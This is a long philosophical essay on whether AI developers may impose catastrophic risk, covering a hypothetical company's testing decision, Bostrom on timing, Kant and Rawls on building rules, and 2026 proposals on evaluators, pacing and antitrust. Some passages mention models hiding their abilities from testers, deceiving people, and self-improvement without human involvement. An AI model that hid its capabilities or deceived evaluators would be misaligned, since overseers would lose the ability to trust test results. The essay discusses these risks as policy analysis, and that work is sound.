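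On the *ex ante* view Alder may release, because a customer loses $200 if Alder waits and an outsider loses only $1 if it doesn't. Measuring the losses in dollars makes the case for release look slightly stronger than it is, since a poor villager would pay less than a rich one to avoid the same danger, though she has as much to lose. The *ex post* view is harder to apply, since there is a 99 percent chance that nobody dies. But contractualists judge principles, and if developers made 300 such releases, the chance of at least one accident would be 95 percent. Some people would then die so that others could have a product two months sooner, and they could reasonably reject a principle that allowed this.

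In his own proposal, Hansson starts from a right not to have others expose us to risk, and asks what can override it. If every risk had to benefit the person who bears it, all road traffic would have to stop, because a stranger's trip to the shops doesn't benefit me. So he allows people to exchange risks, as when you and I endanger each other by driving and both gain from having roads. The risks can also be of different kinds. For example, I might live near the factory that makes your medicine while you live near the one that makes my paint.

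But a society could meet that condition while giving all the dangerous jobs to one class, as long as that class was slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds a fairness requirement, that a person's exposure to risk must be part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Alder's release fails this requirement because it is not part of such a system.

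### Where the verdicts part

If the same release had a one in a million chance of killing everyone alive, and posed no other danger, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, at a cost of $80 billion.

| Test | 1% chance of killing 1,000 people | One in a million chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Justification to each person, *ex ante* | Allowed | Allowed |
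| Justification to each person, *ex post* | Forbidden as a general practice | Unclear |
| Hansson's fair system | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The *ex ante* verdict on the second danger is strange. Each person loses $10 worth of safety, but each customer still comes out $190 ahead, so the customers have the stronger claims. The rule against adding up complaints, which kept the headaches from outweighing Ann's complaint, also keeps eight billion people's complaints from together outweighing the customers' claims.

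Rüger has another objection that bears on unfinished tests. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one weak and 25 strong, and makes you choose which he shoots at. Shooting at the weak box will kill the person inside, while shooting at the strong ones will leave 25 people slightly disfigured. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, you should save her, because her claim to live outweighs each of the others' claims. But if the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage then has only a 1 in 26 chance of dying if the villain shoots at the weak box, and on Rüger's figures each has better prospects under that option. The *ex ante* view therefore implies that you should let somebody die because you can't see who it is.

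A developer could exploit this. If Alder ran tests that showed which hospitals its model endangers, patients there would have strong complaints, but their complaints stay weak as long as Alder doesn't test. Frick partly solves this problem by excusing ignorance only where there are justifiable limits on what we must spend to find out. Alder could bear a two-month delay. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* instead proposes discounting a complaint only for real chance in the world, not for our ignorance. Alder's model either already has a fault or doesn't, so Alder couldn't use its uncertainty about the fault to discount anyone's complaint.

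### The taxi and the bridge

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that leading AI companies are already taking risks that nobody has the right to take. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it starts to rise and asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1 percent chance of killing them all.

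Häggström compares Sam Altman's decision to release GPT-5 with that of a driver who asks the passengers before risking four lives to save five minutes. A new model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but releasing it puts eight billion people at risk who were not asked, and nobody knows the odds.

He doesn't demand zero risk. He wouldn't mind a one in 10³⁰ chance that GPT-5 would end civilization, because crossing a street is probably more dangerous to the world. A one in a million chance gives the same 8,000 expected deaths as above, which he says deserve very serious weight. But he doesn't say that this alone makes the release forbidden, because philosophers still dispute whether we should multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms.

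The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. His own is 2 percent, partly because AI might save us from other disasters. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but he says the current risk, which he puts in double digits, is far above it. He also warns against applying the limit to each model separately. If 35 releases each carried a 2 percent risk, human extinction would be more likely than not. To keep the total risk near 2 percent, each of the 35 could carry only about 0.06 percent.

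The double-digit estimate is a judgement that many researchers would dispute. Häggström replies that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release, which seems right even for someone much more optimistic than he is. In Hansson's example, I check a revolver, find it empty, and may say that I know it isn't loaded. If somebody then points it at my head and asks whether he may pull the trigger, I can still sensibly say no. Similarly, Alder's first two months of clean results might support an engineer's working assumption without being enough to justify a release.

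Finishing the tests wouldn't satisfy Häggström either. He objects that testers can't try every situation, that a clever model might hide its abilities, and that testing a dangerous model already exposes the testers to it. He calls the procedure "strictly speaking, useless" because it relies on the honesty of the model under test. That goes too far, since a test that a deceptive model could pass will still catch a model that readily explains how to attack a water plant. But his objections do mean that four months of clean tests would show less than Alder might like.

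OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and no global catastrophe followed. That outcome is weak evidence that the decision was right. Hansson describes an engineer who sends a heavy load over a bridge that has a 50 percent chance of collapsing. She was wrong to send it even if the bridge holds.

### Ordinary risks and permanent ones

Defenders of the companies can reply that all of us endanger strangers without asking them. A man who drives to the cinema slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die, and he doesn't need the pedestrian's permission to drive.

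This shows that imposing a risk without consent isn't always wrong. It does much less to justify Alder's conduct, because driving comes with licenses, speed limits and compulsory insurance, and most people gain from having roads. The villager doesn't impose a comparable risk on Alder. She may well benefit from AI in general, for instance if her clinic gets cheap and reliable diagnoses, which is a reason to count AI development as partly for her sake. But skipping two months of tests adds almost nothing to that benefit.

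Insurance matters more here than it looks. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as a necessary part of what justifies everyday risks, and argues that the *ex ante* view can't explain why victims should get it. If the gamble was fair to everyone beforehand, it is hard to see what the loser is still owed, yet most of us think she is owed quite a lot.

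Money can replace a wrecked car and give some help to a dead man's family, but it can't help after a disaster that also kills the family or ruins the courts and insurers needed to settle the claim. A developer therefore can't justify risking such a disaster by promising compensation, and may take the risk only if the probability is much lower than would be acceptable for harms it could compensate.

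### What delay costs

Waiting to build superintelligence can also kill people. Bostrom (2026) makes the fullest case for this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He writes that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching with a chance *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, meaning *x* is below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

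In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom finds that waiting a while for better safety is usually even better than accepting a 97 percent risk, so he doesn't recommend accepting it. He considers only people now alive, and when he posted the paper on a forum, he added that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall.

The argument is a serious one in Alder's favor. At 170,000 deaths a day, a release that brought such cures forward by five seconds would save about ten people, as many as the accident in the first example would be expected to kill. But Alder would have to show that an early public release brings them forward at all. Birch will probably have a comparable model on sale by then, and Alder can give medical researchers supervised access while it finishes testing. An accident could also provoke a backlash that delays cures. If there is a 1 percent chance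 of a backlash that sets medicine back by a year, the expected delay is more than three and a half days.

Even if Alder's wait really did postpone the cures by two months, about 10 million people would die in that time, or 0.13 percent of the world's population. Tests that cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.13 percentage points would still save more of the people now alive. (The figure is about 0.4 in Bostrom's model, which assumes a higher death rate.)

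Bostrom's own results support finishing the tests. He recommends moving quickly until the system exists and then, in many of his scenarios, pausing for some months or a few years, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the system itself. He also finds that launching when tests go well and waiting when they don't works better than any launch date fixed in advance. Alder has its model and is halfway through its tests, so this is about the worst time to stop testing. Bostrom does warn that a badly designed pause can push work to less careful developers or create a bureaucracy that reduces no real risk, but Alder's four months are for a specific set of tests with an end date.

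The surgery comparison also leaves out the patient's choice. Suppose AI carries a 30 percent risk of killing everyone and would otherwise add 20 years to each life. Going ahead would raise the life expectancy of someone with five years left to 17.5 years, but lower that of someone with 60 years left to 56. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and sick have an interest in speed that the young and healthy may not share. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and this omission is the biggest gap in the argument.

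### What could stand in for consent

Literal consent from everybody is impossible. If each of us had a veto, any one person could stop others from driving or heating their houses with coal, which Hansson says would result in "a society of stalemates". Häggström concedes the point. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, he asks instead for democratic consent, given by well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for a solid majority of the world's population.

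A majority can properly decide to build a dam, because the law limits what it may do to the minority and a later majority can reverse course. Nobody can reverse an extinction. If 60 percent of humanity accepted a 5 percent chance of it, the others would face the same 5 percent, and I doubt

 that a vote alone would make that fair to them. A vote would still be much better than a decision by a company's directors. For smaller risks, a law that requires independent tests, compensation and a power to stop the release is probably as close to consent as we can get.

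Opinion polls are a weaker substitute, and the ones we have don't help the companies. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position, though Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the finding. In 2023 about 60 percent supported a six-month pause. The questions were about superintelligence or AI in general, not two more months of tests on one model, and Americans are only about 4 percent of the people at risk. So the polls can't show that the world has refused Alder's release, but it would be odd to read them as consent.

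A legislature that has not forbidden a release does not necessarily consent to it, though Alder might say that legislators know about the danger and have chosen not to act. Silence can mean consent when a chairman asks for objections and everyone present understands the proposal and could easily speak up. But a legislature may be silent because it is deadlocked or because the companies lobbied it. California's legislature did act, passing the safety-testing bill SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Legislatures also cannot consent on behalf of people in other countries.

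Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing harm that may be irreversible. They regard this as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

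The argument isn't settled law. Druzin and colleagues admit that the principle's exact content is in dispute and that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens our existence. Precaution is also an uncertain guide if delay causes irreversible losses too, as Bostrom says it does. And the duty would fall on states, so it wouldn't determine how long Alder should test. But if Druzin and colleagues are even roughly right, a government that does nothing is neglecting a duty, and Alder can't treat that neglect as permission.

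### What a missing rule changes

Without an agreed norm, Alder may honestly misjudge how much testing is enough, and we should blame it less for a reasonable mistake. But the villager's claim on Alder is no weaker, and if anything it is stronger, because she lacks the inspectors, standards and liability that help protect her in other dangerous industries.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, finds that such mechanisms are "nascent or absent" for AI. Even assuming that companies and governments would take cost-effective precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5 percent for each of the 24 kinds of risk they considered, and above 10 percent for five of them. Under many risk management frameworks, a 10 percent chance over five years would be intolerable. A regulator given such estimates for a dam would require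 an independent inspection, even if they were opinions that biases may have inflated, as the study acknowledges these may be.

Read strictly, Hansson's rule would forbid any new technology until a fair system for its risks existed, so it would have forbidden the first cars. A reasonable developer could try to supply the missing parts of such a system itself. Alder could publish its test results, let outsiders check the tests and block the release, and buy insurance for people who aren't its customers. These steps wouldn't amount to a social system, but they would give the villager some of what such a system is meant to provide.

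Option (b), the early release, includes none of this, so it fails Hansson's test. It probably also fails the test of expected benefit. If Birch's model is on sale at the same time, having Alder's too might be worth $5 to a customer instead of $200. The total gain would then be $50 million, less than the $100 million value of the expected deaths. Alder's extra profit changes little, since most of it would come at Birch's expense. The release could pass the *ex ante* contractualist test, because $5 is still more than $1, but only if the danger to each outsider really is that small. Alder would need to run the tests it wants to skip to find out whether it is.

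## The duty to make agreement possible

A fair system for sharing risks would need inspectors, common standards and somebody with the power to stop a release. Alder can offer to pay for some of this, but it can't create the system alone. Immanuel Kant and John Rawls both argued that people who lack just rules have a duty to help make them. If they were right, Alder must help create such a system as well as decide how long to test.

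### Kant on leaving the state of nature

In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Kant agrees with Hobbes that people can't be secure without a common authority, but he blames the lack of a judge rather than fear or greed. Even well-disposed people would be insecure, because each would do what seemed right to him and no one could settle an honest disagreement. Alder and Birch would be in this position if they sincerely disagreed about how much testing is enough.

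Kant concludes that people who can't avoid living side by side must leave the state of nature and accept public laws. Until they do, nobody has to respect another's possessions without assurance that the other will do the same. Two people who both want to stay in the state of nature therefore do each other no wrong by fighting, but Kant thinks they do wrong in the highest degree by wanting to stay there. By the same reasoning, Alder might do Birch no wrong by competing hard, yet still act wrongly if it is secretly glad that no testing rule exists and works to prevent one.

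In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argues that even in war, states may not use assassins or poisoners, break the terms of a surrender, or incite treason in the enemy state. Such acts destroy the trust that a later peace requires, and a war without any trust could end only in extermination. He also argues that a treaty does not make peace if one side signs it while secretly keeping a pretext for the next war.

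An appendix to the same essay contains a test that a company could use. An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the plan behind it would fail if it became public. Suppose Alder means to sign a testing agreement and then skip the tests that Birch can't see. That plan would fail as soon as Birch heard of it. A plan to hire Birch's engineers by paying them more could still work if Birch knew about it. Kant warns that passing the test doesn't prove a plan is just, because someone with overwhelming power can announce an injustice and carry it out anyway. Openness would therefore be much weaker evidence that a developer's plans are just if that developer had a decisive lead.

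### Rawls on arrangements that don't yet exist

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes natural duties, which people have whether or not they agreed to them. One of these, the duty of justice, requires us to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us, and to help establish just arrangements where there are none. Not having signed an agreement doesn't exempt Alder from this duty.

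Rawls first limits the duty to help to cases where the burden on us isn't too great, and later to cases where it is small. Writing to Birch takes little effort, so the duty covers it under either limit. Letting outsiders read internal safety records takes staff time and might reveal a few secrets, which a rich company can bear. Abandoning a whole line of products isn't a small burden, though it might not be too great if the danger were serious enough, and Rawls gives no formula for deciding this.

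The limit applies only to helping build new arrangements, so it doesn't permit Alder to injure the villager when being careful is expensive. Because the arrangements must be just, the duty doesn't support a testing club that Alder and Birch design to keep a newcomer out.

### Whether a company has these duties

Kant wrote about persons and states, and Rawls's natural duties hold between persons, so a company might object that it is neither a person nor a state. But its executives can certainly have duties, and they keep them at work, whether or not the company can have duties of its own. Applbaum's citizens of Roland, who poison people on behalf of clients, wrongly assume that their work releases them from their duties.

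A better objection is that Kant's duty falls on those who can't avoid one another, whereas Alder could close. Kant provides an answer in a footnote to *Perpetual Peace*, where he says that I may tell a neighbor who lives outside the law either to join me under a common law or to move away. Alder is free to leave the frontier, but the villager can't move away from Alder, so if Alder stays, it has more reason to help create rules that protect her.

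Companies also differ from Kant's lawless individuals because they already have a government, so Alder and Birch should help the legislature regulate AI rather than act as a private legislature themselves. Meanwhile, they should make it easier for a rule to work. If Birch is in another country, the two governments would have to agree on the rule, and the companies could contribute mainly by showing that inspection is possible.

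### Which conduct builds assurance

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, identifies five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate. The table applies them to the earlier game, in which Alder gets 4 if both companies wait to finish their tests, 3 if it alone rushes, 1 if both rush and 0 if it alone waits. Alder should wait if it is more than 50 percent sure that Birch will. Each row changes one thing, and if that is a payoff, it changes by half a point.

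| Factor | What changes | How sure Alder must be |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Alder has better evidence that Birch will wait | 50%, but Alder is likelier to reach it |
| Shared upside | Both waiting is worth 4.5 | 40% |
| Low exposure | Waiting alone is worth 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Rushing alone is worth 2.5 | 40% |
| Shared downside | Both rushing is worth 0.5 | 33% |

If all four payoffs changed together, Alder would lose nothing by waiting, whatever Birch did.

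Some conduct damages these prospects. When a secret breach comes out, it reduces trust in every developer's promises, including those of companies that kept theirs. A false claim that Birch skips its tests gives other developers a reason to skip their own. Alder can also make verification impossible, for instance by deleting training records, forbidding staff to talk to inspectors, or building a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. Rawls's limit on how much the duty can demand does little to excuse these acts. A company that refrains from secret breaches and false claims gives up only what it would have gained by cheating or lying. Building a model whose reasoning nobody can follow is a harder case, because that model might also be the better product.

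Other conduct makes agreement more likely. If Alder reports an accident, Birch learns about a danger that may also exist in its own model, and so sees less value in racing. Alder also becomes more believable because it has published something embarrassing. Outside evaluators can increase trust by checking Alder's claims.

Verification can also reduce how much a developer loses by waiting if its rival releases early. In the earlier example, Alder had to be 60 percent sure that Birch would wait, and it stood to lose $80 million if it waited and Birch released early. If an inspector would warn Alder soon enough to cut that loss to $60 million, Alder would need to be only 33 percent sure.

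Finally, Alder can propose terms that would make a joint wait more valuable to both companies. It should ask whether it would sign the same text if Birch had written it. For example, a rule that nobody may release a model more capable than the current leader's may sound responsible when the leader proposes it, but it also protects the leader's position.

### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of frontier companies, mainly addressed trust. It didn't call for anybody to slow down yet, only for the tools to do so to be ready in case the world needs "the option to buy time". An engineer who sees no reason to slow down today can still want to be able to later, which probably helps explain why so many signed.

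John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose researchers at Alder and Birch all privately want a way to slow down, but each group thinks the other doesn't. If both stay quiet, neither learns that it is mistaken. A public list of names would show each group that the other agrees.

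A list of signatories doesn't show what their companies will do. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that no single actor was willing to stop alone. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to begin designing mechanisms before the government got involved. Several signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, were in a position to start that work.

### Amodei's steps and principles

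In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give embedded evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He didn't insist on this order, but he considers the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set standards voluntarily while legislators work, because passing laws takes time.

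Amodei also explained why he thinks extra time is worth having now. When others called for a pause in 2023, models couldn't yet deceive people or carry out attacks in any serious way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about these dangers. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in revealing ways, and he believes another year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a joint slowdown would be more useful now than in 2023.

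Holland & Knight, an American law firm, describes several agreements the companies might make. One would require a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain rate to pass specified alignment tests before anyone develops it further. Others would limit the computing power used in training, the kind of training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

On 30 November, Amodei turned from agreements to law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles:

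1. Companies would assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as at release. They would also publish serious incidents.
2. A government body or an authorized third party would test models and audit companies. If a risk were unacceptable, the authorities could block a release, and also training or internal use.
3. Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
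4. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. An agency could extend the wait.
5. A model that reached a set level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security. If it didn't, the authorities could stop its training or deployment.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people taking part. It would give researchers time to study a new model before it helps design another. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version.

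Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they obeyed every rule, as thezvi notes with approval. A company that wanted a law mainly to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either.

David Sacks objects to the compute threshold in Anthropic's model bill. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports his claim that the bill covers any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, including later training. He puts today's frontier models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times more, and notes that California and New York set their limits at 10²⁶. A startup that adapted a free model above the bill's threshold might need audits and embedded evaluators.

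If this opponent's account of the draft is accurate, the bill doesn't fit Amodei's assurance that the burden would fall wholly or disproportionately on frontier companies. One argument for a low limit is that better methods let developers do more with the same computing power every year. But Anthropic could meet most of the complaint by agreeing to a higher limit, and whether it does will be better evidence of its aims than another essay.

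### OpenAI's common measure

Under OpenAI's plan, developers would have to prove that their safeguards are good enough before crossing each capability threshold. The idea comes partly from an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November. He wants companies to decide in advance which improvements in monitoring each threshold requires (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

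The proposed measure is perplexity. As a model reads a text, it assigns probabilities to what might come next, and the lower the probability it gave to what actually came next, the higher its perplexity. InfoQ reports OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a newer model that has helped solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was on average equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and the newest model's to choosing among 2.1.

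Perplexity is attractive for an agreement between companies that don't trust each other because an inspector could run the same text through Alder's model and Birch's and compare the results. The text would have to be new to both models, since a model could score well on text it had memorized. A more serious problem is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and later training can make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving its predictions. OpenAI accepts that developers would need other evaluations as well.

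OpenAI hasn't proposed a number for the first threshold, so two companies could endorse the plan and still disagree about whether either had reached it. But OpenAI is sensible to make monitoring the first requirement, because an inspector will have trouble verifying much else if people can't tell what a model is doing.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are the part of these plans that companies have begun to carry out. The precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. In October, Anthropic began giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

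CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted information. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, currently needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

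These terms give rivals information that the White House accord doesn't. Birch can read what METR publishes about Anthropic, but an accord auditor reports to the company's own board. However, Reuters, in a story carried by CNA, had reported that same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. That worry is reasonable, since a detail of how a company trains its models may be both valuable to competitors and essential to judging the risk. But a company could also use it as an excuse to withhold unfavorable findings, so METR's right to object publicly to a redaction is valuable.

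The evaluators' independence is in dispute too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that they shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is paying for the work of another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. On the day the companies announced this, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from a common pool or from governments.

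METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Such ties are a good reason to have several evaluators, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong. It would help even more if somebody other than the developer chose the evaluators.

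Alder would also learn nothing about Birch from evaluators working at Alder. To reassure each other, both companies would have to let in evaluators who ask much the same questions. Sam Altman has promised similar access at OpenAI, but a rival can't rely on his promise until it knows the terms.

### What antitrust law allows

American companies that agree to slow AI development together could violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts judge many agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But some agreements are illegal *per se*, so courts condemn them without considering their effects. These include agreements between rivals solely to restrict output, and a court might treat a promise to develop AI more slowly as one.

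Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. Alder's argument would be very similar to the society's.

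Lawyers disagree about how much legal risk the AI companies face. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the companies hurt their own position by what they said, when they could have described a joint effort to write safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is less worried. He thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe help competition, and that the law protects restraints ancillary to legitimate cooperation.

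Clubic also describes a case in which cooperation went wrong. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. So a common testing standard should be a minimum, and each company should remain free to test more.

There is little official guidance on how competitors may cooperate. The US government withdrew its guidelines in December 2024, and AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* found no replacement as of July 2026. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former officials see little need for an antitrust exemption for real safety work. It also cites a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks, and the Justice Department's procedure for reviewing planned collaborations in advance. The 2014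 statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate their pace or release dates.

The legal risk therefore depends heavily on the form of cooperation.

| Form of cooperation | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One company decides by itself to admit evaluators | Very low, since rivals agree on nothing |
| Rivals share technical details of attacks and software flaws | Low |
| Rivals do safety research together but set their own release dates | Moderate |
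| Rivals promise to finish their safety tests before release | Uncertain |
| Rivals agree on release dates or on limits to training | High |
| Each company obeys a law that sets such limits | Very low |

Alder's conditional promise falls in the uncertain group. Even an offer that Birch refused could cause legal trouble, because the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over invitations to collude, including one against U-Haul in 2010 over truck rental prices. Alder can lower the risk by publishing its own testing standard and leaving release dates out of the offer. An outside body could check both companies without sharing either one's plans with the other. Alder could also ask the Justice Department for a review before making the offer.

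Congress is considering a narrow exemption. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, relaying Bloomberg, describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that legislators had put the proposal into the annual defense bill. As described, the proposal wouldn't cover an agreement to slow down.

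*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that some companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called the bid "moat-digging." PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar doubts among legislators and smaller technology companies. OpenAI, however, says it doesn't need a waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

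A law that binds each company separately would avoid the problem. Asianet Newsable mentions a federal framework by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and Senate negotiations over a bill that would require safeguards and give the government a role in testing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a much stricter bill, by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, which would ban superintelligence. Kant would have preferred a law to a private pact anyway. A pact binds only those who sign it, and the public can't vote out the people who wrote it.

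### Calling for agreement while carrying on

A company can sign every appeal for a slowdown without changing what it does. If it promises to slow down once everyone else agrees, it can continue without breaking that promise as long as anyone refuses.

Some evidence supports this suspicion. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei first called for slower progress while METR was still doing that review. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability and an international body to inspect developers. It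 said that companies could begin voluntarily, but three and a half years later developers still have no yearly limit.

None of this proves bad faith, since sincere and cynical developers can both race while calling for a slowdown. To tell them apart, we should look for steps that would do little harm to an honest company but seriously harm a dishonest one. Accepting inspection is a good example, because a company that keeps its promises has much less to fear from it.

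Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the data behind an unflattering finding, though it also redacted a great deal. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, argued that revealing what drives the speedup would show others how to go faster. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports him, because rivals who know more about one another's progress may take more risks. But his argument is about research methods, and it wouldn't justify hiding whether the company had finished its safety tests.

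The terms of an offer also help show whether a company is serious about reaching agreement. Birch could accept a list of tests, a named inspector and a date, but nobody can accept or refuse "we favor common standards". A proposal is also more credible if it would hurt the company making it. A freeze on capabilities suits whoever is ahead, whereas a waiting period before new models can be used to improve their successors hurts the leader most, because it has the best model to set aside. Anthropic and OpenAI could go further by each adopting part of the other's plan. Anthropic could publish its perplexity figures, and OpenAI could try the waiting period.

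A company that blames antitrust law should be able to show that it has asked for permission. Mondaq quotes Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that anyone at a frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Altman has said that companies needn't wait for an exemption or a law to start reassuring the public, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

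The offer should also come early enough for the other side to act on it, and it should give a date when the company will stop waiting for an answer. Birch will probably release in two months. If Alder writes this week, the two companies have time to find an inspector and agree on what to check. If Alder waits until the seventh week, its offer is probably meant for publicity.

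## How much restraint to show when rivals may not follow

Suppose Alder writes to Birch this week and Birch never replies. Alder has done its part to make an agreement possible, but it still has to decide how long to wait alone. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem as it arises in charity. When some people who ought to give refuse, those willing to give might owe more, the same amount, or nothing.

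### Three views of a fair share

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy argues that people owe the same amount whether or not others do their part. He treats helping others as a project that everybody shares, so no one has to sacrifice more than she would if everyone contributed. Suppose six AI developers ought to fund safety research that costs $600 million, or $100 million each. If three refuse, the other three still owe $100 million each. They may generously cover the rest, but they have no duty to.

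Other philosophers think those willing to contribute must also cover the shares of those who aren't, at least when lives depend on it. Peter Singer argues in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond has just as much reason to wade in when other people nearby do nothing. On this view, the three willing developers owe $200 million each, if they can afford it and the research would save lives.

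Murphy's view has an awkward result when two men pass a pond where two children are drowning, and one man walks away. The other pulls out one child, which was his share, and could easily go back for the second, but Murphy's principle doesn't require him to. If he leaves the second child to drown, his indifference surely appals us largely because he ought to go back. Murphy suggests instead that it appals us even though he breaches no duty. Anja Karnein, in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014), has a better explanation. It is unfair that one man has to do all the work, but his complaint is against the man who left, and it doesn't justify letting the second child drown.

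The least demanding view is that nobody has to contribute until the others do. That makes sense for a project that fails unless nearly everyone joins. If the research were worthless without the full $600 million, three developers who paid a total of $300 million would waste their money.

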